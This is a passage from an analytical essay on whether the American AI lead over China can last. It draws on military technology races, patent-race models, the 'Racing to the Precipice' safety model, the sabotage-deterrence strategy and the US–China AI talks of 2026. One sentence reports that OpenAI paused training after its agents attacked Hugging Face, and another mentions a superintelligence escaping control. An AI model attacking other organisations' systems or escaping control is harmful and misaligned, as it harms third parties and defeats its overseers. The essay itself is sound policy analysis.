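pairs. With 300 parts there are about 45,000 pairs, and with 300,000 parts there are about 45 billion. Most of these pairs never interact, but engineers have to find and fix the ones that do. The F-22 also runs on 1.7 million lines of code.

On this view, copying is quicker than inventing only if the follower has laboratories, tools and skilled workers good enough to use what it learns, and the leader's knowledge can spread. In 1906, a German engineer could understand most of a new battleship by studying it, and German factories could switch from civilian work to making much of what the navy needed. Stealth coatings, by contrast, have few civilian uses, so a country can't develop the skill to make them by making something else.

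Much of the knowledge is now tacit: people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. It is also spread among thousands of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a fraction of the project's knowledge. Even the United States has lost such knowledge. When it needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, few records from the 1980s remained and almost all the experts had left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and over $90 million.

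A follower that steals the plans for a technology may still be unable to build it. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli says that stolen plans may be out of date and may not explain how to make the materials or fit the parts together. The follower also needs the right tools. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to copy them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, in breach of Western export controls.

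Copying may not save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, but at those prices it is 16 to 30 percent. Lower Chinese wages probably account for some of the saving.

Farley objects that the two main cases, Dreadnought and stealth, are too different to compare because Dreadnought combined existing technologies while stealth required new research. He suggests precision-guided weapons as a better modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and relied on several very new components. They added that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. On radar, the F-117 looked as big as a golf ball,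 and the F-22 looks as big as a marble.

That reply makes the cases more alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. Germany already had better armor than Britain in 1906, while China's aircraft industry in the 1990s could make only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China would probably have taken longer than Germany even if fighters were no more complex than battleships.

The atomic bomb and the long-range missile also fit the theory poorly, because they were among the most complex projects of their time and rivals still matched them within a few years. One possible reason is that a bomb has to work only once, while a fighter engine has to work for thousands of hours, so an engine copied with small errors may be useless.

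### Chinese progress since 2019

China has since made much faster progress with its fighters than Gilli and Gilli's account would suggest. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a study from a British defense think tank, estimates how far China's J-20 program had come in five years:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| J-20s in service | about 50 | about 300 |
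| J-20s built per year | about 20 | about 120 |

*China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 500 J-20s by December 2026. The United States built 187 operational F-22s before production ended, though it also has hundreds of F-35s. Bronk describes the current J-20 as technologically mature and expects China to have around 1,000 by 2030. He also finds that at least two Chinese air-to-air missiles outrange their American and European equivalents.

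Gilli and Gilli argued that China couldn't catch up cheaply or quickly, not that it was bound to fail, and two decades of work and tens of billions of dollars are consistent with that. Their doubts about the engine still look justified. But they treated the aircraft's weak points as a sign that the American lead was secure, and China has built hundreds of the aircraft without fixing all of those weaknesses. Nobody knows how well these aircraft would do against American ones, because China last fought a war in 1979.

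### Money and organizational change

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by how much the hardware costs, whether it has commercial uses, and how far a country's armed forces must change to use it well. High costs keep out poor countries. The need for deep organizational change can hold back even the richest and most experienced armed forces, because such change threatens the people who run them.

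The aircraft carrier is his best example. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for those ships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Britain lost its lead even though it had the ships and the know-how.

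Horowitz's theory is less able to explain China's delay in making jet engines. It predicts that they should have spread quickly, because China could afford them, they have a huge commercial market, and China's air force hardly had to reorganize to use them. Gilli and Gilli explain the delay much better, and they criticize Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. The two theories mostly address different stages, since a country has to make a technology before its armed forces can use it well.

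Organizational capacity is also hard to measure before an organization has tried to change. If an analyst decides that a navy lacked capacity only after the navy has failed to change, no case can disprove the theory. Horowitz acknowledges a similar risk of circular reasoning in explanations based on military culture. A technology can also spread slowly because countries choose not to adopt it. Many countries able to build nuclear weapons have relied on American protection instead, so their lack of a bomb does not show that it was hard to copy.

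### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares the short leads and the long ones on six variables and adds frontier AI:

| Variable | Battleships and missiles | Stealth, engines and lithography | Frontier AI | What this suggests for the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the design | Main ideas widely known | Shape visible, materials and methods hidden | Anyone can question a model on sale, but weights are secret | Shorter |
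| Scarce inputs | Major powers had them | Special materials and tools | Advanced chips | Longer |
| Tacit knowledge | Existing industries had much of it | Decades of specialized experience | Important, but Chinese developers already have much of it | Shorter |
| Cost | Affordable for a great power | Very high | Very high to train, low to copy weights | Mixed |
| Organizational change | Modest | Modest | Large for armies and companies | Uncertain |
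| Did the leader keep moving? | Britain did, the Soviet Union paused | ASML did, F-22 production stopped | Yes, so far | Longer |

Any pattern across these cases is weak evidence, because many explanations would fit five cases compared on six variables. The cases are also famous, so they may not represent leads that ended quietly, which historians rarely study. All the long leads are recent, so something else that changed after 1960 could account for them. Two of them haven't ended, and a working Chinese lithography machine would make one look much less impressive.

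With those limits in mind, AI models have more in common with the technologies whose leads were short, while the chips used to train and run them are more like those whose leads lasted. In distillation, roughly speaking, a developer asks a model millions of questions and uses the answers to train a similar model. Rivals had no comparable way to copy the F-22.

Small errors also matter less in most AI work than in jet engines. Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. A chatbot that is wrong slightly more often than its competitor can still attract millions of users, especially if it is cheaper. Errors matter more in long hacking tasks, because one bad step can ruin the attempt.

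Tacit knowledge still matters in AI, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have gained much of it by training large models themselves. Their position is much better than that of Chinese aircraft makers in the 1990s, and closer to that of German industry in 1906.

Chinese AI developers' main disadvantage is a shortage of chips, which resembles the Soviet navy's trouble with propellers. The lithography lead therefore supports the AI lead, and could keep doing so long after any particular American model is obsolete.

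Horowitz suggested in 2018 that expensive computing would slow the spread of AI, while finished algorithms would spread easily because they are software. Both have happened. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and anyone can download K3. High costs keep most countries from competing, but they hinder China much less because it can spend heavily and concentrate its chips in a few companies.

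The United States could repeat Britain's mistake with carriers if its military resists organizational change. Horowitz thinks the Pentagon accepted Project Maven relatively easily because software that analyzes drone video doesn't threaten any powerful group of officers. Large swarms of cheap drones might threaten the status of fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. He says the Pentagon declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier, because of such resistance. China's armed forces also have habits to overcome. Bronk says their pilots followed very rigid procedures until about 2020, but their training has since become much more realistic.

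A new AI model makes older ones obsolete, including the leader's own, much as Dreadnought did to older battleships. But American data centers can run the new model too, so they keep their value, as Britain's shipyards did. The United States has invested the most in today's chips, so it would have the most to lose if a new approach worked well on weaker or very different chips.

The American lead in AI models also depends much more on constant progress than the lead in jet engines does. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and fifteen years later it is still unclear whether China has an engine as good as the F-22's in regular service. If American AI companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers at their recent pace could catch up in general ability within about half a year.

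## How the trailing country can respond

The American lead would be safest if China stopped trying to catch up. Economists have studied when a trailing competitor gives up, mostly by modeling companies racing for a patent.

### When a small lead ends the race

In a patent race, only the first company to finish gets the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes make every rival quit, depending on whether a company that is behind can leapfrog the leader.

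Suppose a patent is worth $10 billion and takes 20 months of steady work at $200 million a month. One company is a month ahead, and each can see the other's progress. If the follower stays in, it will have spent $3.8 billion by the time the leader finishes, and it will get nothing. It could try working faster, but the leader would notice and do the same. So the follower quits at once, and the leader can finish at whatever pace is cheapest.

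Now suppose the same work consists of two successive breakthroughs, each of which comes at random and takes ten months on average. The leader has made the first and the follower hasn't. To win, the follower has to make its first breakthrough before the leader makes its second, and then make its own second before the leader does. Each step has a 50 percent chance, so the follower's overall chance of winning is 25 percent, worth $2.5 billion. The race will last seven and a half months on average, so staying in costs about $1.5 billion. The follower therefore stays in, even though it is ten months behind instead of one.

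Hidden effort has a similar effect. If the leader can't see right away how hard the follower is working, the follower can pull ahead before the leader reacts.

Unlike the company that quits, China has kept competing from behind. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead in late 2022. Several of the assumptions that make a follower quit do not hold for AI. Companies hide their unreleased models, so neither country can fully see the other's progress. Second place is also valuable, because the country that finishes second can still use its model in its factories and armed forces. In the steady race, a second prize worth more than $4 billion would keep the follower competing.

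If AI progress comes in jumps, as Bessent assumes, China has another reason to keep competing, because it could make the next one. That is less likely if jumps come mainly from scale, since China has far fewer chips than the US.

### Why close rivals take more risks

A trailing country that stays in the race may try to save time by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

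A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

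s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still wins, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is higher than that. The chance of disaster is then:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, the risk of disaster is highest when the teams are close in capability, and hostility raises it further. Less obviously, the risk also rises when the teams know more about each other. Suppose hostility, *e*, is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average gap between them is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent.

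These numbers illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, that less safety always means more speed, and that the teams can't make agreements. But an unsafe AI system can slow its developer down. OpenAI, for example, paused training because its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The incentive is visible in Washington, though. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He later told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to ChinaTechNews.

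In this model, a wide American lead would make AI safer, which is a point in Bessent's favor. But Δ is the gap to the nearest rival, and Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, which matched most of Anthropic's April advance in 16 days. A lead over China gives an American company little room to be careful if it fears losing to another American company.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A trailing country that expects to lose can also try to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would do this rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the 1940s, Americans debated a preventive attack when their country was ahead, but here the trailing country would have the motive.

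Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers. A state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would want to stop the project even if they doubted that the state could control its AI, because a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger them too.

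The trailing country could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run through a cyberattack. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centers' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his coauthors think sabotage is easy enough that the threat of it is already a deterrent.

Sabotage is more useful to the trailing country when the lead is short. An attack that delays the leader by three months halves a six-month lead. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a crash may erase only a few hours or days of work. To do more damage, a saboteur would have to destroy hardware or introduce an error that nobody noticed for weeks.

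It is difficult for a government to know when to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Suppose it thinks that the bid's success would be as bad as a war, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the bid and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance that the bid is real exceeds 20 percent (0.10 / 0.50).

Suppose also that one large training run in 20 is a real bid, and that the government's spies raise the alarm for 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of ordinary runs. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is

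(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent

The government would attack, and it would be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks and his coauthors expect espionage to reveal a lot because AI companies have weak security, and they suggest inspections to reduce uncertainty further. Good spies would certainly help, but a research feedback loop might look like ordinary progress for its first year, as in the earlier worked example. Even the company running it might not know when it had become dangerous.

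Dispersed data centers are another problem for a saboteur. If the United States has nine times China's compute, China would have to disable 89 percent of American compute to draw level. Stopping one company's largest training run would require disabling far less, but the company could move the work elsewhere. Cyberattacks might still succeed against a dispersed project because its sites share software and exchange data constantly.

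An attack could also escalate. To reduce this risk, the strategy proposes making the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war, and building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This might work for covert cyberattacks, which governments often answer quietly. But an American president seems very unlikely to treat a missile strike on a data center in Tennessee as limited, even if it was far from any city.

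The United States could sabotage Chinese data centers in return. China has fewer chips and would struggle to replace them, so it could easily end up further behind. This makes a Chinese threat of sabotage less credible while the American lead is modest. The threat would become more credible if Beijing believed that losing the race meant losing everything, as Bessent has been saying since April.

### What China says and does

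In official statements, China describes AI as a major contest but does not name a point at which a country wins it. In its 2017 AI plan, the government called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on applications.

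In 2026, Chinese officials mostly talked about cooperation between equals, as the foreign ministry did in May. In New York in November, Ambassador Xie Feng made a similar case for cooperation on governance. But in September the ministry complained of fearmongering in response to calls to slow the most advanced models.

Policy is better evidence of what leaders believe than public statements, because a government that expected a decisive jump might not say so. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a useful technology that strengthens many industries, which is the aim of the AI Plus plan. They are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In his account, China is competing to make models cheaper, to spread their use, and to build robots and other machines that work in the physical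 world, all at the same time.

Chan gives two kinds of reasons for this. Beijing prioritizes manufacturing, where China already has the supply chains. Chinese companies also lack the chips and capital for an American-style race, so they have had to make models that need less computing. If China prefers broad use, it would keep to this course even with more chips, but if the shortage is what holds it back, it might switch to pursuing AGI as soon as it could. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already talk about reaching AGI.

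China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip helps to separate the two. In May, the US reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Those 750,000 chips would have about 85 percent as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. A government that expected the race to end soon should have wanted them immediately. Yet Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China building its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind in doing so.

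Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives reasons for the reluctance. American rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. China was also unwilling to build critical data centers around a supply that Washington could cut off. These reasons fit a government planning for a long contest, but they could also fit one that expected a jump and distrusted American chips enough to go without them, so the evidence is only suggestive.

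Chan calls China's chip effort "Manhattan Project-like". The comparison fits the size of the effort, but a complete supply chain will take many years to build. If Chinese leaders thought the next few American models would decide the competition, they would expect their main project to be finished too late to help.

So far, China has responded by continuing to build, copying what it can and reducing its dependence on the United States. This does not look like preparation for a last-minute attack on a winning rival, though outsiders would not expect to see plans for sabotage.

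### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The talks did not begin with Mythos. Chinese and American officials held their first formal AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A second round of the AI talks never took place, and the process stopped when Trump returned to office. It resumed in 2026:

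| Meeting | What the two sides announced | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New government talks on AI, with a planned protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Agenda and arrangements |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent | How it would work |

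Both governments announced the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

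The channel may be of little use in an emergency. In the collection *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Sam Bresnick expects it to fail because China has trouble sharing information and communicating during crises. He also reports that Beijing suspects American talk of safety is meant to keep China in second place.

The military understanding is harder to judge. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). It quotes Xi as wanting the two countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Neither side had explained by late November how the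 arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

A requirement for human approval of strikes would be difficult to enforce, because camera footage can't show whether the officer who approved a strike examined the evidence or clicked a button after two seconds. Human approval might mean little at the pace of Maven's use in Iran, which involved more than a thousand targets in a day.

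The two sides did not agree to binding rules, inspections or a slowdown. Trump opposed global AI regulation at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries also left their dispute over chips unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

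The dialogue could still reduce the risk, because the two governments plan to exchange methods for testing models before release. A better test lets a developer be safer without falling as far behind, an effect that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. But in that model, information is dangerous when it shows rivals how close they are, and former American officials want some of this information. They told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

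### Whether the American lead made the talks possible

The US lead alone can't explain the history of the talks since 2024, though Bessent said in May that there would be none if China were leading. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, and the talks stopped anyway. They resumed in 2026 after a change of mind in Washington.

The timing in 2026 also gives little support to his view that China negotiated only because it was far behind. The first agreement came in May, a month after Mythos, when the American lead looked large. The more detailed one came in September, after Kimi K3 had convinced many people in Washington that the lead had shrunk to weeks. If his view were right, China should have lost interest over the summer.

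The terms also suggest that neither side had much more leverage than the other. In May, Bessent said the United States would put its own practices and values into the AI rules and "roll those out to the world", as Lawder reported. But so far the agreements treat the two sides alike, with each agreeing to warn the other and share its testing methods. China has made no visible concession to American values, and analysts at Fudan University read the talks as an American admission that China had become a peer.

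Bessent has one good piece of evidence. The Commerce Department tightened access to chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China went ahead with the meeting. A country that felt strong enough to do without the relationship might have canceled. But the summit also covered trade and Taiwan, so Beijing had other reasons to attend.

### Narrow leads, wide leads and agreement

People who think a wide lead favors agreement focus on the leader's position. A country that is far ahead can slow down safely, and it can survive being cheated. Suppose both countries promise to stop training larger models, but a secret training program could run for four months before anyone discovered it. A leader that was a year ahead would still be in front when it discovered the program. A leader that was three months ahead might not be, so it would be foolish to sign.

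The opposite view is that an agreement to stop would freeze the follower in second place, which is worse for it the wider the gap. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for this reason. When the follower has almost caught up, it loses much less by stopping, and the leader gains less by continuing.

The Cold War supports both views, for different kinds of agreement. In 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, the two governments set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. They agreed to limit the number of their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

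The AI agreements of 2026 resemble the hotline and could have happened whatever the size of the lead, or with no lead. Limits on training new models would be closer to the missile agreement, and it would be much harder to get a trailing country to accept them.

Washington and Beijing could also agree to a halt. Washington would accept one only if the American lead were longer than the time needed to discover cheating, and the lead would also have to be short enough for Beijing to accept being frozen at that distance. Suppose Beijing would tolerate a lag of three months at most. If cheating would take four months to discover, no lead satisfies both countries. If inspectors could discover it within one month, any lead between one and three months would do.

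Better inspection could therefore do more for an agreement than a longer or shorter lead. The size of modern training runs should help, because the largest data centers are visible from space and use enormous amounts of power. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips inside were doing, which satellite images can't show.
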